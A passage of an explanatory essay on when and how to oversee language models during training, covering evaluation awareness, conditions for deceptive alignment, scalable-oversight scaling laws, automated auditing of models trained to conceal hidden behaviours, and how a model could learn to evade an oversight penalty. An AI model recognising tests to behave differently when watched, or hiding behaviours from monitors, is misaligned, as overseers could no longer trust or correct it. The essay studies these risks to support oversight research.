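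Hubinger thought that the language models of the time had not taken this step, and he considered it quite unclear when pretraining alone would make it worth taking. The step could eventually help a model answer questions about machine learning by examining itself. It is more useful to an agent, because a good plan depends on who carries it out and where, so he expected situational awareness to arise early in the training of agents.

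The Situational Awareness Dataset benchmark tests several forms of this self-knowledge. One is the ability to recognise an evaluation, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes. Researchers have begun to measure that ability at successive stages of training.

### Recognising tests

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this ability in two sizes of Olmo 3 at four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a final reasoning version. They built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then tested whether the probe could separate real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

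The probe already separated the two in the base models. It did clearly better after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Its direction was nearly the same in the three post-trained versions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Post-training seems to have reshaped a distinction that already existed.

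The meaning of the base result is less clear. User conversations and benchmark questions differ in subject, style and purpose, and the forum report on harm shows how easily an untrained network can carry such differences. The probe came from separate prompts, so it could not simply learn the benchmark's style, and it did better than a random direction. However, the comparison did not include step 0, and at several layers the probe ranked the prompts the wrong way round. Finding out when the distinction first appears would require running the probe on the pretraining checkpoints.

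The researchers also had a language model judge whether the answers to 1,000 benchmark questions showed any awareness of being evaluated. The table gives the share of answers with at least weak signs of it.

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning version | 3.2% | 6.1% |

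Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. Part of the rise may also reflect how the models write, since base models are not trained to reason aloud before answering and so have less occasion to comment on their situation. The probe's score barely predicted which answers would show awareness. But when Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the "evaluation" side of the direction, the answers mentioned evaluation more. An overseer should therefore not treat a model's failure to mention a test as proof that it didn't recognise the test.

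Reinforcement learning can raise the rate much further. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI, examined an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Over that run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

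Recognising a test changed how models behaved. When the researchers inserted remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" into a model's reasoning, or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed. In the project's main experiment, the researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Over the same training, stated awareness of evaluation rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. OpenAI warns in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* that this increase in awareness may have confounded the result.

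Stated awareness in o3 rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6. If both rates cover the same tests, the rise in stated awareness would explain less than a fifth of the improvement, even if every newly aware answer had avoided a covert action. For o4-mini, it could explain just over half. Awareness that the models didn't write down could make the confound larger, but these figures don't measure it.

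According to its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints in July 2026 and found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. Such a comparison can show whether a model is worse than its predecessors, but it is less reassuring if the models differ in how well they recognise the tests.

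### What deceptive alignment requires

A model that behaves better because it recognises a test may have no plan. It may simply have learned what people expect in such situations. Deceptive alignment demands more. Hubinger and colleagues set out three conditions for it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), for a model that has learned to pursue some objective of its own:

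1. The objective extends across updates to the weights, so the model cares about what happens after training changes it.
2. The model can represent the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and it has some idea what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does.

They illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach corner B, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The robot has two training episodes, then three more after its weights stop changing. If it goes to B in the first episode, training modifies it to go to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can reach B in all three later ones.

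A small extension shows how far ahead such a model must look. Suppose that T training episodes remain, that use after training continues indefinitely, and that the model values each episode at γ times the one before. Pursuing its aim at once is worth 1. Waiting until training ends is worth γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + …, so waiting pays only if

γᵀ / (1 − γ) > 1.

γ must be at least about 0.995 with 1,000 training episodes left, and at least about 0.99999 with a million left. In this simple model, an early checkpoint must be much more patient than a late one to have a reason to deceive. The calculation assumes that training removes the aim after a single slip. In practice, gradient descent makes only a small correction after each slip, which gives the model less reason to wait.

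If one of the conditions for deception is missing, a misaligned aim should be easier to find. A model whose aims don't extend beyond the current episode has no reason to protect them from modification. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of a scientific assistant that has learned to follow its curiosity even when this is harmful or dishonest. If its curiosity extends only to the current episode, it will take a harmful opportunity in a test even when it knows that training will penalise this. A model without situational awareness is also much less able to manipulate the test.

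This is the most favourable period for adversarial testing, because the aim exists and the model does not yet hide it. Testers still have to find situations that reveal it. Carlsmith points out that an aim limited to one episode can motivate pretence if people might shut the model down during that episode. On long tasks, such a model could behave much like one with permanent aims.

### The dispute over order

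How long the favourable period lasts depends on whether a model learns about its training before or after it acquires aims, and on whether those aims are already the right ones.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model will probably start with proxies, which are simpler objectives that correlate with the intended one. A proxy needs less supporting machinery than the intended objective, so a step-by-step process such as gradient descent can build it sooner. The model may then learn what training rewards before training has corrected its aims. It can then behave well for strategic reasons, which removes most of the pressure to correct those aims, and the wrong ones may become fixed.

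In his talk, Hubinger adds that improving a good proxy soon stops raising a model's score. If a game always puts a coin at the right-hand edge of the screen, an agent that seeks the edge scores as well as one that seeks the coin. Better knowledge of the world keeps raising the score for longer, so a model on a difficult task should understand its training before its aims are right. Training can then correct the aims by connecting them to the model's knowledge of what its developers want. It can also leave the aims unchanged while the model uses that knowledge to behave well, which is deceptive alignment.

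David Wheaton expects a safer order. He raised the question in *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (DavidW, 2023) and answered it in a longer essay, *Deceptive Alignment is &lt;1% Likely by Default*. He argues that pretraining teaches a model what following instructions and respecting ethical limits mean before it has any aims about the world, so post-training only has to direct its behaviour at concepts it already has. Even a flawed concept is enough to prevent deception at first, because a model that can't tell its own aim from the intended one has nothing to conceal. He expects long-term aims to develop last, since each training step rewards performance only on the current batch.

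Wheaton also argues that gradient descent would not favor developing long-term aims or situational awareness, because neither helps a model deceive without the other. The two parts of an induction circuit form even though they also depend on each other, but a weak induction circuit already improves predictions slightly, whereas a slightly longer horizon brings no benefit in the calculation above until it crosses the threshold. Wheaton's argument is weaker for situational awareness, which could develop by itself if it helps an agent do its work.

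A model that starts with the intended aim might not keep it either. Once the model can reason about its training, many different long-term aims would lead it to behave equally well in training, so a slight bias toward simpler aims could shift it from the intended aim to another. A rough grasp of what developers want may also be just another proxy for what they want.

Each order implies a different deadline for the first check:

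| Order of development | Likely result | Latest safe start for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Aims become right, then the model learns about its training | Little to gain from deception | Possibly late in training |
| Flawed aims, then knowledge of training and a long horizon | Deceptive alignment possible | Before the last of these appears |
| Understanding of the intended objective, then aims, then a long horizon | Training can correct the aims first | Before aims become long-term, probably in post-training |
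| Right aims that later drift | Deceptive alignment possible late | Any early start, but checks must continue |

The dispute matters less if training reaches much the same result whatever route it takes, a view Hubinger leaned slightly towards. In that case, the overseer would learn little about the final aims from an early inspection and would have to rely on later ones. Studies that vary only the random seed show that small abilities can emerge at very different times, but they do not show whether the runs end with the same aims. No one has directly observed any of these orders in a large language model, and Wheaton's figure of under 1% is a judgement rather than a measured rate.

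### Whether pretraining creates anything to oversee

One view is that a text predictor has no aims of its own for an overseer to find. In pretraining, the next token comes from the corpus whatever the model predicts, so the model gains nothing by making a worse prediction now to influence what happens later. Wheaton concludes that pretraining is very unlikely to produce long-term goals. Hubinger also guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining alone would not produce deceptive models, because predicting text is a simple objective that a model can adopt directly.

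The opposing view is that a good predictor of human writing has to represent long-term planning and behaving differently when watched, because people do both. On this view, post-training then develops one of the many characters that the model can imitate. The results from Tice and colleagues support this, since the assistant character had different tendencies in different base models and some of those differences survived identical post-training. They also cite earlier work in which models drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining when researchers trained them further.

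These views are compatible. A base model may have no aim to protect and still contain the tendencies that post-training uses to build an assistant. If so, an overseer has little reason to search a base checkpoint for concealed plans, but good reason to measure how it portrays an AI assistant and how much that portrayal depends on the prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that beginning post-training close to the intended values could make a model less likely to acquire a wrong aim early and then protect it.

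### The period between informative tools and evasion

Barnett's case for early oversight depends on there being a period when oversight tools are informative and the model can't yet evade them. Current training methods probably include such a period. By the end of pretraining, a model can represent harmful content and show measurable tendencies as an assistant. The arguments for strategic deception at that stage are weak, even according to Hubinger, who considers deceptive alignment the default outcome of machine learning in general.

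When the period begins depends on the target. According to one informal report, directions for harmful content became usable in Olmo 3 7B by around 7% of the first stage of pretraining. Tice and colleagues give results for dispositions only from midtraining onwards, so their two-option test might become informative well before then. A developer could check by running the test on earlier checkpoints to find where scores start to move away from 50% in a consistent direction.

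The end of the period is harder to locate because it also varies with the tool. A behavioural test loses value once the model recognises it and acts differently, which a model can do without a hidden aim. The base versions of Olmo 3 may already represent part of the distinction between tests and real use, and in the experimental OpenAI run, the rate at which models said they recognised a test rose about tenfold during reinforcement learning. A tool that reads activations could stay useful for longer, since the model would have to change its internal representations and not just its answers, although training against the tool's output could cause this.

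The available measurements are only precise enough to suggest the stage of training in which the period ends. For behavioural tests, it probably ends during post-training, most likely during reinforcement learning on long tasks, because this rewards planning and gives a model reasons to understand its situation. The end could also come earlier in later models. Tice and colleagues note that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help later models infer when they are being watched, and each new pretraining corpus is likely to contain more of these discussions.

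## How capable the overseer has to be

An overseer must be competent enough to recognise whatever a checkpoint contains. Barnett's second claim is that a model near initialisation can't help with this. That claim is a problem for proposals that make the model part of its own overseer.

### Building the overseer from the model

One design is Hubinger's Amp(M), a person assisted by the model under training. Another adds a second output head to the network. This is a small extra set of weights, r and c, that turns the final hidden state h into an acceptability score:

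a = r · h + c.

In both designs the overseer can use what the model has learned, so it should improve as the model does. But both need a model that has learned what people find acceptable, and Amp(M) also needs the model to give coherent answers. At step 0, the extra head is only a linear probe on a random network. With labelled examples it could learn to flag particular words, but the network has no learned concept of harm for it to use.

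Some ability to check reasoning develops during pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights on six datasets. The researchers gave each checkpoint a question, some faulty reasoning and the word "Wait," and looked for signs that the model had noticed the error. They found at least one such sign in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset when the errors came from another source, and in 154 when the errors were the model's own. Accuracy also rose with training, and its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining compute averaged 0.76.

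Requiring only one success is a lenient test, and a model is more likely to pass it when given more questions. One trivia dataset had 2,961 questions with errors from another source but at most 83 with a model's own errors. The researchers also kept a model's own errors only if every checkpoint of the same size had made them. The gap between 231 and 154 is therefore weak evidence that models are worse at correcting their own errors. Judging acceptability is also harder than checking a sum, because acceptability depends on what people want.

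A competent model may still be a biased judge of itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research in which a language model recognised its own outputs and scored them higher than other models' outputs. The paper recommends using a different model as overseer, partly because of this bias and partly because copies of the same model might collude.

### Using a model that is already trained

A finished model from an earlier training run can oversee a new one from step 0. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta came close to testing this in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026). They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights from scratch for 21,000 steps. At each step, they split passages into an opening and the next 128 tokens. One finished model rewrote unsafe continuations, and another judged the candidates for safety and quality. The new model then trained on the winner. In one version,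 the new model's own text competed with the rewrite. The judge rarely chose the new model's text at first but chose it more often as training went on.

| Training method | Quality, ordinary openings | Quality, unsafe openings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 1.3% | 2.4% | 85.2 |
| Rewrites only, no judge | 1.6% | 2.4% | 96.7 |
| Judge picks original or rewrite | 5.3% | 25.8% | 96.4 |
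| Judge picks model's own text or rewrite | 32.4% | 12.1% | 97.5 |

Quality is how often a separate judge preferred the model's text to that of a fully pretrained model of the same size. That pretrained model scored 76.9 for safety, compared with 85.2 for the ordinary run, whose text was almost always worse. The two models had different training data, which may explain part of the gap, but poor text also gives a safety judge less to object to. In another experiment, a model trained on its own unjudged text collapsed into meaningless but safe sequences of words and symbols. Even a competent overseer therefore can't assess behavior the model hasn't yet developed, and it may give an early checkpoint a good safety score that falls as the model learns to write.

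Most of the safety gain came from changing the training text. Rewrites alone raised the score by 11.5 points. Letting the model's own text compete added only 0.8 points, but it greatly improved quality on ordinary openings. An overseer can do useful work on the data from step 0, whatever the state of the model, because the data already contain harmful material.

The overseer also needed training as a judge. One judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was an open model that had already completed post-training, but it began close to chance at judging both safety and quality. It tended to prefer continuations that felt complete over ones that made sense in context. After training as a judge, it scored above 90% on both tasks. This suggests that a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it can oversee another model.

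### When the new model overtakes its overseer

A finished overseer starts far ahead of the new model but may not stay ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this problem with games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_model − E_overseer)/400)).

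Each language model had separate ratings for playing the two sides of a game, and a general rating from a website where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues proposed that skill at a game stays flat until general ability reaches a lower threshold, then rises in a straight line until an upper threshold, where it levels off. The lower threshold is the minimum competence for an overseer.

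They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a model 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

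The result for debate is much less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Splitting oversight into smaller steps helps only when the task favours the overseer. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. The overseer then wins half the time against a model 400 points ahead in general ability. With one intermediate model, each of the two stages succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. A second intermediate model lowers the total to 56%. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and two-stage oversight succeeds 6% of the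 time.

A developer could apply the same idea within one training run by using each checkpoint to help oversee the next. However, the calculation treats the stages as independent, and a flaw that escapes one inspection could become a flaw in the next overseer. The games are also much simpler than real oversight, and the researchers told the models to act as adversaries. In the coding game, more capable models did better mainly because their altered programs worked more often, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

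Other studies support this trend. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a weaker model's supervision improved a stronger one more when the two were closer in size. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested over 600 pairs of models and found that adversarial testing became much less successful once the target was more capable than the tester. If the testers stay the same throughout a training run, a falling success rate may show only that the model has become more capable than they are.

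Greater capability doesn't fix every failure. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models served as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program could solve. Their accuracy was 30 to 49 percentage points below the best possible, and the shortfall had no detectable link to capability, although a sample of nine models can reveal only a large effect. Supplying a procedure raised the average accuracy of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Before replacing an overseer with a stronger model, a developer should check whether better instructions would be enough.

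There is little practical experience with such protocols. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them to oversee stronger models in production.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can now carry out much of an audit. To measure how well they do it, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, for which they trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

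With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models with the strongest training against confession.

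Haiku 4.5 is newer than Llama 3.3 and probably more capable, so a capability gap is unlikely to explain most of the failures. The agent often used its tools badly. In two thirds of the audits where it could request plain-text continuations but had to write the openings itself, it never requested any. In other cases, the agent found the right evidence with a tool but drew the wrong conclusion.

This agent would give an overseer ten guesses even when run on an untrained model. For a baseline, the overseer can run it on a copy of the model being tested that lacks the hidden behaviour, and count how often a guess names that behaviour anyway. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, are common enough in language models to be obvious guesses.

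### Asking a language model what an activation means

Some interpretability methods use a language model to describe activations in words. The subject (the model under inspection) must be competent if it writes the description itself, but it need not be able to write at all if another trained model does.

An activation oracle belongs to the first group because it is a fine-tuned copy of the subject. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took an activation v from the subject and inserted it into a prompt that asked the oracle a question about it. At the place reserved for v, they changed the oracle's own activation h to

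h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

They trained the oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about the subject's instructions or the text it had read, and in others the oracle had to give the words just before or after the activation. They then tested it on 20 models that hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

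This approach cannot work at step 0. The training examples contain about 65 million tokens, which is as much text as Pythia is trained on in its first 31 steps. That is far too little to teach an untrained copy to answer questions. Methods such as SelfIE and PatchScopes use the subject to interpret its own activations without extra training, so they depend even more on what it can already do.

A separate explainer model avoids this limit but has to learn to read unfamiliar activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. When an explainer's activations differed in length from Llama's, they added a learned linear map between the two.

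| Explainer | Sparse autoencoder features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starting from random values | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map first trained to align activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

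The first score measures agreement with reference descriptions. The second is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the activity a description predicts and the actual activity. On ordinary activations, the 70-billion-parameter model did much worse than the subject, even with the better map. The earlier Llama release did as well as the subject, which suggests that similar activations matter more than using the same model.

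Researchers disagree about whether models have any special access to their own workings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers predicted their behaviour better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model trained on data about a second model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the second model did after the same training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) than that of other models. An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a closely related model may explain a model's behaviour well enough.

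A fully trained sibling model used as the explainer would probably need a new map for each early checkpoint, because most feature directions in Pythia change sharply around step 1,000. If the map and explainer were trained on an untrained model's activations, they could learn to name the tokens that those activations encode and produce fluent descriptions of the text. The overseer would therefore have to compare the explainer's descriptions of an early checkpoint with its descriptions at step 0.

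The oracle's answers also call for caution at later checkpoints. Its formula scales every activation to the same strength, so a faint or meaningless one enters the prompt as strongly as any other. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an activation can also contain a concept that the oracle fails to put into words.

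### Adding the overseer's verdict to the loss

An overseer can influence training directly if its verdict becomes part of the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × overseer's penalty.

Gradient descent minimizes the task loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight λ, so the overseer's mistakes also shape the model.

Early in training, an overseer might detect little more than which words are present. Suppose it is a linear probe that reads the embedding eᵥ of each token v and assigns the penalty

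pᵥ = σ(u · eᵥ + b),

where u is the probe's direction and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If token v makes up a share fᵥ of the text, the average penalty P is the sum of fᵥpᵥ over all tokens, and

∂P/∂eᵥ = fᵥ pᵥ(1 − pᵥ) u.

Training therefore pushes each token's embedding in the direction −u, whatever sentence the token is in. The gradient is the same for "poison" in a threat and in a warning label, so the model cannot learn the difference from it.

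The model can also satisfy this probe by changing very little. Suppose that u is the average embedding of 100 dangerous words. If the embeddings are random and have 1,024 numbers each, only about 1% of each word's squared length lies along u. Training could remove that part so that the probe no longer detects the word, even though the other 99% still identifies it.

A penalty on the words the model writes is just as crude at this stage. Suppose the model predicts each word from its frequency alone, and the overseer penalizes the total probability of a few rare words. The total loss is then lowest when each penalized word has a probability of about fᵥ/(1 + λ), where fᵥ is the word's frequency in the training text and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, the model would use these words half as often as they appear in the training text, whether they belong in a safety manual or a threat.

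If the overseer judges whole samples of text, the developers would usually need reinforcement learning to train the model on its scores. That works only if some samples score better than others, so an overseer that gave every incoherent sample the same score would supply no useful signal. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) warns that very early checkpoints produce so few correct answers that the learning signal may be sparse or noisy.

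A more capable model can learn to hide from the overseer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess their hidden behaviours. The models became much less likely to admit to these behaviours, but still showed them more than the original Llama did. The auditing agent's average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which combined stronger training against confession with a different way of implanting the behaviour. Because the researchers deliberately trained for concealment, their results show that it can happen but not how often an ordinary oversight loss would cause it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a related finding that adversarial training can teach a model to hide the trigger for a bad behaviour.

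An extra output head creates a further risk because it shares most of its weights with the model. Training can lower the penalty by changing those weights until the head no longer detects the problem. A separate, frozen overseer has fixed weights, so training can change only the inputs it receives.

Developers can keep a second monitor out of the loss, so that training puts no direct pressure on the model to evade it. If results improve on the monitor in the loss but not on the second one, the model may have learned to hide the problem. The second monitor must rely on different evidence, since two probes that read the same direction would both stop detecting the problem at the same time.

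## Choosing the checkpoints at which to run each tool

A developer who keeps a monitor out of the loss still has to decide when to run it. A tool run too early returns findings that it would also return for an untrained model, but if the developer waits too long, the model may already recognise the test. The three conditions for an informative result suggest four checks that a developer can make at any checkpoint. These checks are a proposal based on the evidence so far, and nobody appears to have tried all four together on a large model.

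### Four checks on a finding

The developer should first run the tool on the step-0 checkpoint and on a weight-matched random model, whose random weights have the same mean and variance as those of the checkpoint being studied. The developer can also make such a model by shuffling the entries within each of that checkpoint's weight matrices, which keeps any unusually large values.

Comparing against step 0 alone is not enough because training changes the size of the weights, and larger weights can make a head look selective even if it has learned nothing. In the untrained transformer described earlier, attention scores had a standard deviation of about 0.41, so the most attended of 100 tokens would typically get less than 3% of a head's attention. If training doubled the query and key weights, a random model with weights of the same size would have scores four times as large, and the top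 token would get about 16%.

One random model gives a rough comparison, and several allow a simple test. With 19 random models, a checkpoint has a 1 in 20 probability of outscoring all of them by chance. Repeating the analysis on each random model takes little compute for probes but a lot for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because a new SAE must be trained for each model. Testing many checkpoints also produces false positives. At the 5% level, a tool run on 154 checkpoints would give about eight even if the model never learned the target.

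The next check directly tests the ability that the target requires. Before looking for deception, for example, a tester could instruct the checkpoint to keep a secret from another speaker. If it can't do this when told to, a negative result on a deception test is uninformative. The test needs enough questions to detect a weak ability. If each question has two options, a score of 60% is two standard errors above chance on 100 questions and four on 400.

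A finding should also appear at neighbouring checkpoints and, where possible, in runs with other random seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Baherwani and colleagues found that individual abilities can still appear at very different steps. Even if a finding appears in all ten seeds, it could be absent from up to 26% of further runs, by the usual 95% bound.

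Agreement between model sizes is weaker evidence than agreement between seeds. The original models in *Pythia* (2023) were all trained on the same data in the same order, so a feature that appears at the same step in three sizes may reflect the data the models had just seen. The shared order also lets researchers link each checkpoint to the exact data seen up to that point and look for the cause of a sudden change. The extra runs in *PolyPythias* include different data orders, which helps researchers tell whether the timing of a feature depends on the order of the data.

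The last check is whether the finding predicts anything about the later model. A developer can measure it at the same checkpoint in several runs and compare the results with how the finished models behave. With ten runs, the correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. If the finding is identical in every run, it may describe the training set-up well, but the developer can't use it to predict which run will go wrong.

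Developers of the largest models usually have only one run to inspect. They can measure the variation between seeds in smaller models and, in the large run, apply a detector from one checkpoint unchanged to the next few. Reusing the detector tests whether what it detects is still present, but not whether it still affects the model's behaviour.

### An illustration with Pythia

Pythia's published checkpoints are step 0, the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000, for a total of 154. The earliest of these are almost untrained. If the learning rate's initial rise, which ends at step 1,430, is linear, the training received by step t is equivalent to about

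t² / 2,860

steps at the full rate. That is 0.09 steps at step 16, 1.4 at step 64 and 92 at step 512. The checkpoints from 1 to 16 can therefore serve as repeat measurements of the null. If a tool's score varies widely among them, similar variation later in training may mean nothing.

The table applies the evidence on timing from earlier sections to this schedule.

| Tool and target | Null checkpoints | Doubtful | Can inform |
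|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for a simple property with labels | 0–16 | 32–256 | 512 onwards |
| SAE, simple features | 0–16 | 32–1,000 | 2,000 onwards |
| SAE, features that depend on context | 0–16 | 32–9,000 | 10,000 onwards |
| Attention test and removal of heads, for induction | 0–256 | 512 | 1,000 onwards |
| Harmful continuations of a text | 0–16 | 32 until the model passes a test on harmless text | After it passes |
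| Jailbreaks | No suitable null | None | None |

This is an illustration for small models. The boundaries combine results from Pythia models of different sizes, and any of them could differ for another target. "Can inform" means that a positive result is worth following up with the other checks, not that a negative result rules the target out.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the model tracks a grammatical distinction at step 512. They would train one probe on that checkpoint, another on step 0 and others on weight-matched random models, using the same sentences each time. If the step 512 probe does clearly better than the others, they would repeat the test at steps 256 and 1,000, training a new probe at each because feature directions are still changing. At step 2,000, they could test whether the probe's direction influences the model's choice of words.

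Before reading any explanations of an SAE's latents, the developer would discard those that also appear at step 0. Circuit analysis of induction can begin once the model predicts repeated random tokens better than the nulls do. Other circuits need their own tests and may form tens of thousands of steps later.

Adversarial testing is the least useful of these tools on Pythia, because jailbreaks don't apply to base models. Harmful continuations are probably not worth studying in the first few thousand steps, when the model can't yet write coherent text even on harmless subjects. Even the final checkpoint is unlikely to meet the requirements for deceptive alignment, so a negative test result for it would be uninformative at any of the 154 checkpoints.

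Running every tool on every checkpoint is rarely necessary. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used 18 of Pythia's checkpoints, seven of them at or before step 512. A developer could start with a similar set, then add checkpoints between those where a score changes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed attention heads through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M but only 20 of Pythia-410M. Developing a test on the smaller model takes less compute, but that model will lack anything that forms only in larger ones.

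A developer planning a new run can also space checkpoints more evenly on a logarithmic scale. Pythia has only three between steps 512 and 4,000, where much of the early change occurs. Saving one each time the step count grows by 20% would give eleven in that range. Over a run as long as Pythia's, saving one each time the count grows by a factor of √2 would give about 35 checkpoints, fewer than a quarter of Pythia's total.

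### Which measure of progress carries over

The Pythia boundaries are in steps, and a developer of a larger model needs some way to translate them. Take a hypothetical run that trains on 15 trillion tokens, with 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens in each step. The rule from Aoyama and colleagues predicts when induction heads start to form:

| Measure | Pythia | Hypothetical large run |
|---|---|---|
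| Steps | About 410 | About 130 |
| Tokens | 0.86 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Share of training | 0.3% | 0.014% |

The token count grows by a factor of 2.5, and the number of steps falls to about a third. The share of training shrinks by a factor of 20, so a developer who waited until 0.3% of the way through the large run would start 43 billion tokens late. These figures are only a rough guide because they fall outside the range of batches and model sizes used to fit the rule.

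Share of training may work better for other changes. In *Learning to Read Out*, the main reorganisation of the output matrix happened after about 18 times as many steps in OLMo-2-7B as in Pythia, but the share of training completed by then differed by a factor of only about 2.5. The OLMo peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance, so this is weak evidence that no single measure fits every target.

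Loss is another possible guide. Dividing it by the length of the text removes most of its dependence on the vocabulary:

bits per byte = (loss per token in nats) / (ln 2 × average bytes per token).

At four bytes per token, a loss of 4.71 nats per token is about 1.7 bits per byte. A developer could train several small models on the same data as the large one, find the loss at which a tool starts to work in them, and use that loss to decide when to begin checking the large model. The developer would then have to confirm that starting point with the null comparison and the ability test.

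None of these measures carries over to post-training, which can change a model's behaviour a great deal with relatively few tokens. Each new stage therefore needs its own baseline. For example, a developer who wants to find out what reinforcement learning has added should compare checkpoints from that stage with the last checkpoint before it. Step 0 should still be used to test whether the tool responds to learning at all.

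### Why an unfinished model can look weaker than it is

An ability test can also fail because the checkpoint comes from the middle of a run. Developers usually keep the learning rate fairly high for much of pretraining and lower it towards the end. At a high rate, each batch of text pushes the weights past their best values, and the next batch pushes them somewhere else. A model with one weight shows the effect. Let the loss be ½hw², let the random error in each gradient have variance σ², and let η be the learning rate. For small η, the weight settles into a fluctuation around zero that raises the average loss by about

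ησ² / 4.

Lowering the learning rate to a tenth therefore removes 90% of this excess. Real networks are far more complicated, but the same reasoning suggests that a checkpoint may have learned more than its raw scores show. The late jump in accuracy in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* fits this explanation, although the training data also improved while the learning rate fell.

The model may also not respond in the way a test requires. A base model can respond to a question by writing more questions, because lists of questions occur in its training text. The 2023 first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, addressed both problems. Anthropic warned that a model tested in mid-training may lack later fine-tuning stages, and that its performance may not grow in proportion to compute during a run. It committed to fine-tuning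 such models before testing them.

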